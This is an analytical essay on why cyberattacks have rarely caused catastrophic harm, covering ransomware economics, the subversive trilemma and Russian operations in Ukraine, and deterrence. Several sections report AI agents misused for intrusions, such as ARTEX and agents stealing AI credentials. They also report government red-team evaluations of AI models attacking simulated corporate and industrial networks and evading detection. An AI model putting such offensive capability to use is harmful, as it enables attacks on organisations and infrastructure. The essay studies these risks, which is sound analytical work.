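Herley mentioned ransomware in only one sentence, saying that it works best against people without good backups. It has since become the hardest case for his account, because it removes much of the cashing-out problem. A gang can sell a hospital's appointment records back to the hospital, so it does not need to find another buyer. Victims usually pay in cryptocurrency, which no bank can reverse, so the gang needs no mule to receive the money, although it still has to launder the payment. Choosing victims is also easier, since a company's size and revenue are often public.

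Ransomware fits Herley's condition, since it raised the gain and attacks followed. But it shows that the difficulty of cashing out depended on the business models criminals had at the time, which one invention could change.

The attack on Change Healthcare, an American medical-payments company, is the clearest example of a gap in this account. In February 2024 criminals got in through a remote-access portal that lacked two-step login and locked the company's systems. Andrew Witty, the chief executive of its owner, UnitedHealth, described the breach to the US Senate that May and confirmed that the company had paid a ransom of $22 million. Clinics, hospitals and pharmacies across the country could not process claims normally for weeks. In a March survey by the American Hospital Association, 94% of hospitals reported financial damage and 74% reported direct effects on patient care. UnitedHealth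 later put its own costs for 2024 at about $3.1 billion, nearly double its first estimate.

UnitedHealth thus lost about $140 for every dollar the criminals received. In the WannaCry attack of 2017 the ratio was far more extreme. Victims sent about $250,000 in ransom, while the economic losses exceeded $4 billion, according to Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*. That is about $16,000 of damage for each dollar paid. (The US government attributes WannaCry to North Korea, and its purpose is still unclear.)

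Herley's condition includes the attacker's gain and cost, but not the victim's loss. It can explain why criminals launch few attacks, but not why a single attack does limited damage, because a gang may profit from $22 million while causing billions of dollars of harm to people it has no interest in. The gang's need to make a profit therefore does not explain why the Change Healthcare attack didn't do worse damage.

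### Firms that nobody bothered to attack

Murphy and Stone apply this reasoning to companies. They distinguish "leading-edge" organisations, mostly big technology firms that spend heavily on security, from "trailing-edge" ones that run old software, patch slowly and have few security staff. They cite a British government survey in which only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks, 40% used two-step login and 19% had trained staff in security in the past year. Most such firms still escaped serious attack, and Murphy and Stone argue that the firms' managers were mostly right to expect that nobody would bother to attack them.

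The shortage of skilled attackers is central to their explanation. Breaking into a varied network took human judgement at nearly every stage, and people with these skills could usually earn a comfortable living in legal software jobs. The ransomware group Conti advertised vacancies that required considerable knowledge and training. Fear of arrest also deterred some people.

They forecast that AI would remove these limits. Software agents would do the work between choosing a target and stealing its data, people with little technical knowledge would join in, and investigators would find it harder to identify the attackers. Neglected firms would then face many more attacks, even if their defences stayed the same. Murphy and Stone think that AI will also help defenders, but mainly those with the money and staff to act on what it finds. Many of the others start spending on security only after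 an attack has hurt them.

Their evidence for the past is indirect. They note that many firms were badly protected but few suffered serious harm, and infer that nobody bothered to attack. The same pattern would appear if attacks were common but usually did little harm. In that case, cheaper attacks would add fewer serious losses than they expect. Each explanation probably holds for some firms, and the surveys they cite cannot distinguish between the two.

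### Criminals with AI agents

By late 2026 there was some evidence to test the forecast against, much of it about ARTEX, an open-source tool for *penetration testing*, which means trying to break into a system to find its weaknesses. ARTEX connects to language models and runs them as agents, which carry out tasks in many steps with little supervision. The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026), a notice dated 13 November, says that attackers had been misusing the tool since at least August. Some intrusions took under three hours from choosing a target to gaining privileged access. The developer withdrew ARTEX on 8 October, but copies kept circulating, and by early November researchers had found more than 1,600 installations exposed to the internet.

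The notice supports Murphy and Stone on several points. The FBI found that ARTEX let people with minimal expertise run complex operations against several targets at once. Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX* reports that ARTEX is particularly effective against systems that get little attention, such as supplier portals and old services.

The largest number in the FBI's notice comes from a compromise affecting customers of ConnectWise, a company that sells cloud backup. The FBI wrote that the compromise had "enabled access" to more than 2,250 downstream customer accounts. According to IBTimes UK's *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using AI to Automate Attacks*, this is the number of customer environments that the attackers tried to sign in to, not the number of confirmed breaches. The security company Arete attributes the campaign to an espionage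 group, so it is weak evidence about criminals.

The South Korean thefts are better evidence, because the FBI describes them as financially motivated. They came to light at Shinhan Bank on 30 September. By 5 October, seven financial firms had reported leaks affecting more than 67,000 people (The Korea Times, *AI-powered attacks on banks expose technological lag in Korea's financial cyber defenses*, 2026). By 14 October, the total was 16 firms and about 100,000 records (The Korea Times, *AI-driven cyberattacks hit 16 financial firms, expose 100,000 records*, 2026). Investigators found traces of ARTEX on a server that they believe the attacker used. Lim Jong-in, a security professor at Korea University, told The Korea Times that human hackers would have needed weeks, if not months, for a campaign of this size (*How AI emerged as new threat in Korea's bank hacking crisis*, 2026).

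The regulator stressed that a hacker had used ARTEX to find and extract the data and that the tool had not acted on its own, according to a report on the Russian technology site iXBT, *Южная Корея приостановила смягчение банковской киберзащиты после атак с ИИ* (2026).

The attacker behaved much as Herley's account would predict once each attempt took little effort. The Straits Times' *South Korean banks on high alert after wave of cyberattacks* reports that the same internet address turned up at all of the first seven firms, and that two other large banks detected and blocked intrusion attempts. Failed attempts evidently did not stop the attacker from trying more firms. The yield varied widely. Shinhan and Yegaram Savings Bank accounted for about 96% of the people affected at those seven firms, based on the figures in Korea JoongAng Daily's *From banks to lenders, suspected AI hacks expose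 cracks*, while Hana Bank lost the data of 89 customers.

Regulators had inspected 555 financial firms by 8 October and found deficiencies at 130, including missing patches and software its makers no longer supported. These deficiencies fit Murphy and Stone's description of trailing-edge firms. But Shinhan, KB Kookmin and Hana, three of the country's largest banks, had spent about $92 million on information security the year before. The attacker avoided their core systems and targeted less protected ones used by employees, contractors and loan agents. Similarly, in the 2017 Equifax breach, staff patched a serious flaw within days but missed one old application, which intruders used to take records on about 148 million Americans. Even an organisation that spends heavily on security can have neglected systems, and cheap automated searching makes it more likely that someone will find them.

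The attacker in South Korea did not immediately turn access into money either. Regulators found no evidence that account or card numbers were taken, and direct theft seems unlikely. The stolen data included names, identity numbers, incomes and loan limits. A fraudster could use these to pose as the bank and phone a customer about a real loan application. That takes work on each victim, though some of it may now be automated too. The number of leaked records therefore measures the extent of the attacker's access rather than the losses, which may come later through fraud that nobody traces to the breach.

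Criminals may also have found a way for AI agents to cover part of their own costs. IBTimes UK reports that Amazon set up decoy systems, which recorded what appeared to be ARTEX agents between 3 October and 5 November. Some were looking for login credentials to commercial AI models, and the attackers used stolen credentials to pay for further searches. A thief can use such credentials directly, without a mule or a buyer, and shift part of the cost *C* to somebody else. Amazon had only moderate confidence that ARTEX was involved, and could not verify what the agents reported achieving outside the decoys.

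Another attacker's behaviour suggests that automation has made it less necessary to choose targets carefully. AWS, Amazon's cloud division, described someone who used AI-assisted scripts while breaking into one brand of firewall. The attacker appeared to pick victims opportunistically, by scanning for vulnerable devices and breaking into whichever ones the scan found.

### More attacks or worse ones

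The evidence that AI makes attacks more numerous and faster is much stronger than the evidence that it makes them more harmful, but even the evidence on number is inconclusive. Inc.'s *AI Is Changing How Cyber Attacks Happen* (2026) reports that the AI company Anthropic examined 832 cases of AI-enabled threats between March 2025 and March 2026, and that attackers used AI to prepare an attack in 67% of them. These are only the cases one company examined, and there is no comparable figure for attackers who did not use AI, so they cannot show how many of the attacks would have happened anyway.

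The largest theft of 2026 involved a lot of old-fashioned deception. On 29 October thieves took about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's biggest cryptocurrency exchange. That is more than four times the Bybit theft of 2025 and probably a record for cryptocurrency. The FBI attributed it to TraderTraitor, the North Korean group it also blames for the Bybit theft, according to Help Net Security's *FBI pins $6.3 billion Binance crypto heist on North Korea* (2026). President Trump said it was not yet clear who was responsible, according to Prothom Alo's *FBI says North Korea behind USD 6b crypto theft from Binance*. If the FBI is right, this was a state operation, but its purpose was money, so Herley's condition still applies.

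Early coverage, including The National's *Binance hack shows AI could make crypto attacks 'more dangerous', analysts warn* (2026), found no evidence that the thieves had used AI. But Binance reported on 3 November that they had spent months on the operation, deceived an employee with a fake job interview, and then misused one of its internal AI tools to get further into its systems, according to The Block's *Binance says hackers used fake job interview, internal AI tool* (2026). In this account, AI was part of the target, and there is no sign that it replaced the people running the operation.

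The theft is close to Herley's picture of a worthwhile targeted attack, with a victim that was rare, conspicuous and extremely rich. Binance said it had stopped 57 other suspected North Korean attacks during the year and had frozen or intercepted about $2.85 billion of the stolen assets, which leaves roughly $3.45 billion. Spread over 58 attempts, that is $59 million each before the cost of laundering, enough to pay a large team for many months. The freeze shows that cashing out can become difficult again. Issuers of some digital currencies can block stolen units, much as a bank reverses a transfer, but they have to act before the thieves convert the units into something else.

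According to Pain and Romanosky's figures on breaches, losses per incident had been rising for years before criminals had AI agents, so a higher average in 2026 would not by itself show that AI was the cause. Where AI agents clearly carried out much of an attack, the known damage per victim has been modest so far, though delayed fraud or better tools could change that. Anthropic expects the software that attackers build around a model to become a better indicator of the danger they pose than the techniques they request, because that software lets the model carry out several stages of an attack without help.

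A large increase in the number of attacks would be costly even if each did no more harm than before. If cybercrime losses rose to ten times GovAI's central estimate, they would reach $5 trillion a year, or around 4% of the world's annual output. Losses would probably grow more slowly than attacks, because criminals would be competing for the same victims' money and firms spend more on defence after an attack. Losses of $5 trillion a year would seriously harm the world economy, but they would not by themselves be a civilizational catastrophe.

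## Why large physical damage is hard to cause

Most of the losses so far have come from stolen money, stolen records, and locked or erased data. The surest way to cause a civilizational catastrophe would be to break machinery that takes months to replace, such as power equipment. Intruders have got into the computers that run such machinery but have seldom managed to do much with that access.

An intruder has *access* to a system when they can read its data or give it commands, and *control over effects* when those commands produce the result they want and only that result. Stealing data takes little more than access, because copying a file works in much the same way everywhere, but a saboteur also has to know what a particular switch does, how the equipment around it will react and what the staff will do once they notice.

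### The subversive trilemma

*The Subversive Trilemma* (2021), by Lennart Maschmeyer, a security researcher at ETH Zurich, explains why access to computer systems so rarely leads to large effects. Maschmeyer treats hacking as a form of *subversion*, which means secretly exploiting flaws in somebody else's system and turning it against its owner. A spy who infiltrates a ministry does the same to an institution. Subversion attracts states because it costs less than war and carries less risk of escalation. But unlike soldiers on a secret mission, who can keep fighting after the enemy spots them, hackers can lose their access once the victim deletes the malicious program and patches the vulnerability.

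Maschmeyer argues that this need for secrecy and the reliance on other people's systems limit three things. *Speed* is the time from the start of an operation to its effects. *Intensity* is how many targets the attack affects and how badly. *Control* covers both the attacker's hold on the target system and the effects produced through it.

Cyberattacks are slow to prepare because attackers have to find vulnerabilities and learn how unfamiliar equipment works, which can take months. A spy can force a locked door, but a hacker whose exploit fails cannot use force instead. The intensity of an attack is limited because attackers can only affect what the computers they reach control, and each additional system they enter increases the chance that someone will notice them. Attackers also have limited control over the effects because they know only the parts of a system that they have studied, and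 even those may react unexpectedly. Maschmeyer cites the Morris worm, which its author designed as a harmless tool for mapping the network but which disrupted much of the early internet.

Attackers face a trilemma between speed, size of effect and control, because improving one usually makes the others worse. Attackers who hurry make more mistakes. Attackers who want a larger effect need wider or deeper access, so they must either accept a higher risk of discovery or work more slowly. Careful control takes time and usually means fewer targets. Maschmeyer concludes that an operation can maximise at most two of the three.

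A simple calculation shows how quickly wider access raises the chance of discovery. Suppose each organisation that an attacker has entered has a probability *h* of discovering the intrusion in any month, independently of the others. With *n* organisations and *t* months of preparation, the chance that nobody discovers it is

(1 − *h*)^(*n* × *t*)

If *h*, the monthly chance of discovery at each company, is 1%, an attacker has a 56% chance of staying hidden for nineteen months inside three companies, but only about a one in 50,000 chance inside 57. This calculation treats discoveries as independent, which they are not, since a security firm that finds a malicious program at one company can warn the others.

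### Five Russian operations

Maschmeyer tested the theory on five operations against Ukraine between 2014 and 2017, all of which he attributes to Russia. He chose a case that favoured the attacker. Russia was one of the world's leading cyber powers and was willing to take large risks. The two countries had similar languages and cultures, Russian spies had penetrated Ukrainian institutions, and many Ukrainian industrial plants used Russian technology. If the trilemma limited Russia there, it should also limit attackers in less favourable conditions.

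He measured speed as the time from the start of development to the end of the operation. For intensity, he counted the devices and people affected and ranked the severity of each operation on an existing scale of 38 kinds of covert action. He judged control by four signs: whether the victim discovered the operation early, whether it failed to produce its effect, how quickly the victim undid the effect, and whether it caused collateral damage. His evidence included forensic reports, leaked emails and interviews with 23 people in Ukraine.

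| Operation | Preparation | Effect | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Election commission, 2014 | 2–3 months | Disrupted the commission's computers days before a presidential election | Staff restored service from backups within about 20 hours |
| Power cut, 2015 | 19 months | Cut electricity to about 230,000 people | Staff restored power within 6 hours |
| Power cut, 2016 | 31 months | Cut about 203 megawatts at a substation near Kyiv | Staff restored power in 75 minutes |
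| NotPetya, 2017 | 6 months | Disabled an estimated 500,000 computers in Ukraine and spread to 65 countries | Victims permanently lost data |
| BadRabbit, 2017 | 12 months | Locked data at about 200 targets | The disruption was minor and reversible |

Only NotPetya had a measurable strategic effect. Maschmeyer estimates that it reduced Ukraine's national output by about 0.5% in 2017, but Ukraine kept to its pro-European course.

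### The power cuts of 2015 and 2016

Sandworm, the GRU hacking group that Maschmeyer holds responsible for four of the five operations, began working towards the first power cut on 12 May 2014. It sent an email about railways to employees of Ukrainian power companies from the server of a Portuguese university, and somebody opened the attachment. Sandworm then needed five months to get from the companies' office computers to the systems that control physical equipment, and another fourteen to learn how to operate them.

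At 3:30 p.m. on 23 December 2015, Sandworm's operators entered commands by hand that disconnected about thirty substations belonging to three companies. They also flooded the companies' support lines with calls, and ninety minutes later they tried to erase the affected computers. About 230,000 people in western Ukraine lost power. Employees switched to manual control and restored everyone's power within six hours. The outage affected less than 1% of the population and about 0.015% of the country's daily electricity consumption, and no Ukrainian newspaper or website put it on the front page.

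All the companies had discovered the intrusion months before the attack, but none reported it or acted on it. Maschmeyer says Sandworm was lucky. Discovery may also be less of a threat to attackers than his theory assumes, because it only stops them if the victim responds.

The second attack was more ambitious. At 11:53 p.m. on 17 December 2016, a program that Sandworm had written for the purpose cut off a substation near Kyiv. There is no count of the customers affected, but Maschmeyer estimates from average consumption that the lost power could have supplied up to about 600,000 households. The grid operator, Ukrenergo, had learned from the previous year's attack and switched quickly to manual control. It fully restored power in an hour and fifteen minutes, while most people were asleep.

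The industrial security company Dragos concluded that the program could in theory have caused a few days of outages by attacking several sites together. It could also have disabled the devices that protect electrical equipment, which might have caused lasting physical damage. But Sandworm had overlooked a quirk in how the equipment read network addresses, so the equipment could not interpret some of the program's commands. Dragos also thought it would be very difficult to damage equipment this way on a large scale.

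The two power cuts are weaker evidence for the trilemma than the table suggests. Maschmeyer counts the preparation for both from May 2014, so the 31 months before the second attack include the 19 months before the first. If we count only the time after the first attack, the second took twelve months, and the more ambitious operation was the faster one. The right figure is probably in between, since Sandworm used what it learned from the first attack in the second. The failure in 2016 also came from one mistake, which another attacker might not make.

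Some analysts think the 2016 attack was only a test. If so, its small effect is weak evidence of what Russia could have done. Maschmeyer finds this unlikely because an attack reveals the attacker's tools and lets future victims protect themselves. The speed of the repairs is better evidence because it doesn't depend on what Russia intended. The staff could run the grid without the computers that Sandworm had taken over, and this would have helped them just as much against an attacker who had prepared in a week.

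### Stuxnet and NotPetya

The clearest case of deliberate physical damage is Stuxnet, a program that sabotaged centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant in Natanz. It combined high intensity with close control, but forensic evidence indicates it took five years to develop. Its developers' control was still imperfect, as the program spread far beyond Natanz, apparently by accident. A Belarusian antivirus company discovered it in June 2010.

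Stuxnet did no comparable damage to the other computers it reached, because its developers had designed it for the equipment at Natanz. The attack depended on detailed knowledge of that equipment, so someone who wanted to damage a hundred different plants in the same way would have to repeat much of the work for each one.

NotPetya took little time to build, and it spread widely. Sandworm hid it in an update to a popular Ukrainian accounting program, and it then copied itself across companies' networks. It also hit targets in Russia, including the state oil company Rosneft. Maschmeyer cites forensic evidence that NotPetya's makers had underestimated how far it would spread. The United States later imposed sanctions on Russia and charged six GRU officers.

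Sandworm was more careful with BadRabbit, which came four months after NotPetya. It made the encryption reversible, and the program did not spread by itself. BadRabbit took twice as long to prepare as NotPetya and reached about 200 targets, most of them in Russia.

Losing control of NotPetya was a setback for Russia, but it also made the total harm much larger. Ukraine's output in 2017 was about $110 billion, so a 0.5% loss is roughly $550 million. The usual estimate of NotPetya's worldwide cost is $10 billion. These figures suggest that most of the damage fell outside Ukraine, although they measure different things.

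Maschmeyer's idea of control combines the ability to make a target system do what the attacker intends, which increases total harm, with the ability to stop the damage from spreading, which reduces it. Sandworm partly lacked the first ability in 2016, and its attack achieved little. It lacked the second with NotPetya, and the attack spread worldwide. An attacker who does not care who gets hurt does not need the second ability. The trilemma therefore explains why cyberattacks are poor instruments of policy better than it explains why they have not caused a catastrophe.

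The first ability still matters a lot for physical damage. Erasing data works much the same way from one Windows computer to another, so NotPetya could spread widely without its makers studying each victim. Machinery varies much more from site to site. None of the five Ukrainian operations combined NotPetya's reach with physical destruction.

### Healey's objections

Jason Healey, a researcher at Columbia University who has twice worked on cyber policy in the White House, found the trilemma compelling but thought Maschmeyer concluded too much from it. In 2013 Healey had similarly observed that the effects of cyberattacks had been either widespread or lasting, but never both.

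Healey's *Cyber Operations and Maschmeyer's "Subversion Trilemma"* (2022) objects that most research looks at one attacker and one target, often the least important kind of attack, rather than at attacks that reach many victims through one shared flaw or supplier. In the SolarWinds espionage campaign, Russian intelligence gained access to 18,000 organisations through a single software company and went on to exploit more than a hundred of them. Healey also points out that the operations Maschmeyer considers most successful, NotPetya and Russia's 2022 attack on the satellite company Viasat, were both of this type.

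Maschmeyer's reply, *The Subversive Trilemma in Cyber Conflict and Beyond* (2022), agrees that cyberattacks can affect a vast number of victims but denies that this makes them useful. The more systems an attack reaches, the harder its results are to predict. Maschmeyer asks how a state could burn down the internet to hurt a rival without hurting itself as much, and what it would achieve by doing so. This is a good answer if the attacker is a government that itself depends on the internet, but a much weaker one if the attacker has no such stake or wants the damage for its own sake.

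Healey also suggested that cyberattacks have looked weak partly because governments have held back, and that a state which feared for its survival might take greater risks. Maschmeyer replied that the trade-offs remain whatever the attacker wants, and that they get worse when the attacker aims for more intense effects. Both could be right, since restraint may explain why states seldom attempt large physical damage and the trilemma may explain why their attempts have achieved so little. But five operations are too few to separate the two explanations.

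Healey and Maschmeyer also disagreed about secrecy. Healey wanted to add it to Maschmeyer's theory as a fourth variable because attackers can choose how much of it they need. The Chinese group Hafnium, for instance, broke into more than 30,000 email servers with little effort to hide. Maschmeyer replied that every operation requires secrecy. He wrote that Hafnium had begun quietly and expanded only after a security company detected it, and that Microsoft soon patched the flaws. Hafnium was also spying, whereas his theory covers attacks that disrupt or damage something. Still, the campaign suggests that attackers who are about to lose access have little reason to stay quiet.

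Physical sabotage by computer is uncertain because a hacker has to produce the damage with the victim's own equipment, which the victim can take back. Maschmeyer made this point in reply to Healey, whose first objection was that the trade-offs between speed, intensity and control are not special to hacking, since bomber commanders in the Second World War also faced them. Maschmeyer replied that a bomb's explosive power is fixed, its makers can calculate it in advance, and it works even if the victim knows it is coming.

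### What AI speeds up

In 2021 Maschmeyer expected AI to help attackers map networks and manage large operations, but also to help defenders detect them. He therefore thought the trilemma would probably remain relevant. Healey objected that only a small minority of organisations could afford AI-driven defences.

Some of the best evidence about what attackers can do comes from tests of advanced AI models by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body. AISI built a simulated corporate network of about twenty machines, called "The Last Ones". Taking over the whole network requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next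 best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

The results improved within weeks. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at first finished in 2 of 10 attempts, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported 3 of 10 for GPT-5.5 and 6 of 10 for a newer version of Mythos Preview. By July, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5 were close to completing the whole simulation, according to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months*.

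A full-length attempt with Opus 4.6 cost only about $85, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* GLM-5.2, which anyone can download and run, cost about $46 and got as far as Opus 4.5, released less than seven months earlier. The developer of a downloadable model cannot monitor its users or withdraw it. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, AISI's paper on its simulations, compared seven models released up to February 2026 and found no point at which more computing power stopped improving their results.

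AISI also has a seven-step simulated attack on an industrial control system, called "Cooling Tower". In April, Mythos Preview failed to complete it because it got stuck in the part made up of ordinary computers, so the result was weak evidence of its skill with industrial equipment. The newer version completed it in 3 of 10 attempts in May, the first time any model had done so.

Both simulations were easier to attack than real networks. The model started with network access, faced no active defenders or defensive software, and was not penalized for actions that would have set off alarms. AISI said it therefore could not tell whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended system. The tests measured how quickly a model can work through a network but hardly measured its ability to stay hidden, and the need for secrecy is a main source of the trilemma.

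Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a later test that did include hiding from defenders, reported that OpenAI's new model consistently found and exploited serious vulnerabilities in a range of targets. But the model scored 52% on evading detection, compared with 51% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and did not succeed against fully hardened targets. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) makes a stronger claim, that with the right tools and access the model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

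The earlier calculation shows why speed and evasion both matter. If AI cut preparation from nineteen months to one, an attacker could be inside 57 companies instead of three with the same 56% chance of staying hidden. But if working faster made the attacker ten times as easy to notice, raising each company's chance of discovering it in a month to 10%, the chance of staying hidden in all 57 would fall to about one in 400. Published tests so far show much larger gains in breaking into systems than in avoiding detection.

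### Whether speed brings control over machinery

Before the 2015 power cut, Sandworm spent five months reaching the control systems and another fourteen learning to use them. AI could probably make reaching the systems much faster. It could also speed up the learning, because much of it consists of reading manuals and working out what the screens show. A model that checked the malware against the equipment's documentation might also have caught the error that spoiled the 2016 attack.

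Other knowledge is harder to acquire quickly. Manuals do not record every change that engineers have made to a plant or how its staff respond to a fault. An attacker can learn these things by watching, which takes as long as the plant takes to go through its normal operations, or by trying commands, which may alert the staff. Practising on a copy avoids both problems, but a software copy is only as accurate as the attacker's knowledge of the plant, and a physical one takes money and people to build.

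The "Cooling Tower" result is early evidence that models can do some of this work, but a 30% success rate would be a serious problem for a real saboteur. If real plants were no harder than the simulation, an attacker who tried ten would succeed at about three and might alert the other seven. The rate may well rise quickly, as it did for the corporate network. Even a high score would show control over only one simulated system, and it would still be unclear how well that skill carried over to a plant the model had never seen.

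That uncertainty would matter less if plants became more alike. Maschmeyer himself expected simpler, more standardised industrial systems and internet-connected devices to make large-scale physical effects easier to produce. An AI that had learned to damage one widely used type of equipment could reuse that knowledge at many sites, which Stuxnet's makers could not easily do.

Faster preparation alone therefore gives an attacker only part of the control needed to cause large physical damage. AI clearly lets one attacker prepare faster and at more sites, but there is still little evidence that it gives reliable control over unfamiliar machinery. Manual operation also protects a plant however quickly the attacker prepared, although simultaneous attacks on many sites could leave too few trained staff. Manual operation would have helped much less in 2016 if Sandworm's program had destroyed the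 equipment that staff needed to switch back on.

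## Motive and deterrence: why capable attackers held back

Some attackers gained access to a power company or control of millions of computers, yet did less damage than they could have. Whether the next attacker will also hold back depends on why these attackers did.

### Four reasons for restraint

An attacker has *no interest* in greater harm when it would bring them nothing they want. *Fear of punishment* holds back an attacker who expects arrest, sanctions or military retaliation. *Expectation of failure* holds back an attacker who wants to do the damage but doubts that the attack would work or the damage would last. *Dependence* holds back an attacker who would lose something they rely on, such as a bank or an export market, even if nobody found out who was responsible.

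Leaving aside the attacker's ordinary expenses, an attack is worth launching only if

*q* × (*V* − *D*) > *a* × *P*

Here *q* is the chance of success, *V* is what the damage is worth to the attacker, and *D* is what the attacker loses through the damage itself. The chance that somebody identifies and punishes the attacker is *a*, and *P* is how much the punishment would hurt. An attacker with no interest in greater harm has a *V* of about zero. If *D* is larger than *V*, the attacker holds back even when success is certain and punishment is impossible.

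### Why punishment needs attribution

*Attribution* means identifying who carried out an attack. Without it, a government does not know whom to punish, so *a* is close to zero. The RAND analyst Martin Libicki pointed out that the penalty has to rise as the odds of getting caught fall. If an attack is sure to succeed and the attacker has a 50% chance of being caught, a penalty worth twice the gain cancels it out, but if the chance is 5%, the penalty has to be twenty times the gain.

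Joseph Nye, a political scientist at Harvard, explained in *Deterrence and Dissuasion in Cyberspace* (2017) why attackers are hard to identify. They can route their traffic through servers in several countries, work through proxies or leave clues that point to somebody else. Many people blamed Russia for a theft of 76 million addresses from JPMorgan Chase until the US Justice Department identified a criminal gang as the culprit in 2015.

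Nye treats attribution as a matter of degree. A government can combine computer forensics with ordinary spying, and it can act on less proof than a court would demand. The attacker never knows how much the victim can prove. Convincing the public is harder. After North Korea attacked Sony Pictures in 2014, many technical experts doubted the American account. A leak suggesting that US spies had been inside North Korean networks reduced those doubts but exposed a valuable source.

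A victim can punish an attacker without knowing who they are by publishing the attacker's code, so that manufacturers patch the flaw and the attacker loses an expensive exploit. Even when the attacker is identified, punishment is not guaranteed. The United States charged six GRU officers, partly over NotPetya, but Russia does not extradite its citizens.

### Gartzke on what an attack would achieve

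Erik Gartzke, a political scientist at the University of California, San Diego, argued in *The Myth of Cyberwar* (2013) that writers on cyberwar had studied what attackers could do and neglected what they would gain. The ability to cause harm is common. Any driver waiting at a crossing could kill the pedestrians, and the United States could probably conquer Canada. Such things rarely happen because those who could do them see no benefit.

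Governments use force to conquer or to coerce, and Gartzke thinks hacking is bad at both. Hackers cannot occupy territory, and victims can usually repair the damage quickly. He imagines that Japan's bombs in 1941 could only disable American ships for a few days or weeks. Attacking Pearl Harbor would still have started a war with the United States, but Japan would have gained almost nothing unless it had an invasion force ready to act before the ships were working again.

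Coercion fails because the attacker has to show what it can do to make a threat believable, and this tells the victim what to fix. Gartzke calls such hacking capabilities "use and lose." The United States could reveal its stealth aircraft in the 1990s without making them much less useful, whereas a hacker who reveals an exploit may lose it within days. Anonymity also makes coercion harder, because a victim cannot give in to an attacker it cannot identify.

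He concludes that cyberattacks mainly help states that can follow them with conventional force, which usually means strong states attacking weaker ones. Russia's behaviour fits this fairly well. It disrupted Georgian websites during its 2008 invasion and attacked the satellite company Viasat as its troops entered Ukraine in 2022.

The scholar Lucas Kello took a more alarmed view in the same year. *Correspondence*, his later exchange with Jon Lindsay, quotes his claim that the "virtual weapon" widens the range of harm possible between war and peace. Kello may well be right, but a great deal of harm short of war can occur without a catastrophe.

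A more serious problem for optimists is that Gartzke's argument covers only attackers who want damage as a means to something else. He acknowledges in a footnote that where harm is its own reward, aggression becomes endemic and threatens the whole of civil society. His argument also assumes that targets can repair damage quickly, so part of the restraint he attributes to motive actually comes from the targets' ability to recover.

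### Dependence

Nye uses "entanglement" to describe countries depending on each other so much that one would hurt itself by attacking the other. In 2009 China's army urged the government to sell some of its huge dollar holdings to punish the United States for selling arms to Taiwan. The central bank pointed out that this would cost China a lot too, and the government sided with the bank. An attack on the American power grid would similarly hurt China by damaging a major trading partner, even if nobody traced the attack or retaliated.

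Some attackers have no such stake. North Korea trades little with the rest of the world. Nye quotes the former CIA director Michael Hayden, who worried less about China than about weaker states with "nothing to lose". Dependence can even push a state towards war. Japan relied on American exports, and when the United States cut them off, Japanese leaders feared that their country would grow weaker the longer they waited.

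Besides punishment and dependence, Nye describes two other means of restraint. *Denial* means defending or recovering well enough that attackers expect to fail. *Norms* are shared rules that damage the reputation of attackers who break them, which is a mild form of punishment.

| Means of restraint | Needs attribution? | Where it works |
|---|---|---|
| Punishment | Yes | States and criminals, though weak attribution blunts it |
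| Denial | No | Small states and criminals, less well against the best state teams |
| Dependence | No | Major states such as China, much less North Korea |
| Norms | To some degree | Major states, less well against rogue states |

In a 2019 Taipei Times article, Nye also discussed "persistent engagement", an American doctrine of continually disrupting adversaries' operations, both to stop attacks and to make them more expensive to attempt.

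### Conficker

Conficker, a worm that appeared in November 2008, gave whoever controlled it far more power than they ever used. It spread through a Windows flaw that Microsoft had patched four weeks earlier and built a *botnet*, a network of hijacked computers controlled remotely. A year later the botnet still had five to thirteen million machines, according to the Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a study for the US Department of Homeland Security. Phillip Porras of the research institute SRI International warned that in the worst case the botnet could disrupt the internet. Many people feared an attack on 1 April 2009, when the newest version of the worm was due to start looking for instructions, but no attack came.

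A week later the controller sent some of the machines an update. It installed one program that sent spam and another that frightened users into paying for fake antivirus software. The update was set to delete itself on 3 May. The Rendon Group thought the controller had probably rented out the botnet.

One possible explanation for the restraint is that security companies, researchers and internet registries had formed a working group to fight the worm. Each day, a formula in the worm generated 250 web addresses where infected machines checked for instructions. The group worked out the formula and registered or blocked the addresses before the controller could use them. The controller then released a version that generated 50,000 addresses a day and let infected machines pass updates directly to one another. The group blocked many of those addresses too, but nearly a million machines had already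 received the new version.

The April update went to machines of this kind, so the controller could still command a large botnet after the group had done its work. That work can explain why millions of machines with older versions sat idle, but not why the controller never used the updated machines for destruction. Members gave the group more credit than this, but the study relied on interviews with fifteen of them. The study also noted that the controller did not seem to have tried very hard.

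Caution is another explanation. *Report Details Why the Conficker Botnet Was Abandoned* (Bekker, 2019) summarises a New York Times article by Mark Bowden, author of a book about the worm. Bowden drew on a 2015 paper in a restricted US government journal, which argued that Ukrainian criminals had built Conficker for theft and that it had grown far larger than they wanted. The alarm it caused made it "too hot to use". The International Business Times reports that malware authors learned from this to avoid very large botnets, which attract the police.

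Conficker may have been less dangerous than people feared. Bowden said in PBS's *Book Chronicles Fight to Save Web From Sophisticated Computer Worm* that the FBI may have known who created it but had not been able to arrest them. The American Scholar's *Worm*, a review of Bowden's book, mentions sixteen others, young hackers arrested in Ukraine for using the worm to take $72 million from bank accounts. This is hard to reconcile with Bekker's statement that nobody used the botnet for anything beyond low-yield scareware.

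Caution may explain why the creators made so little money from such a large botnet. Thieves who steal online have no reason to destroy the internet, so caution is hardly needed to explain why the creators did not attack it. Bowden told the radio programme Fresh Air that they could have attacked it and chose not to. If he was right about their power, their interest in theft was the main protection. Some members of the working group worried that another group or a government might hijack the botnet, and a hijacker might not have had the same motive.

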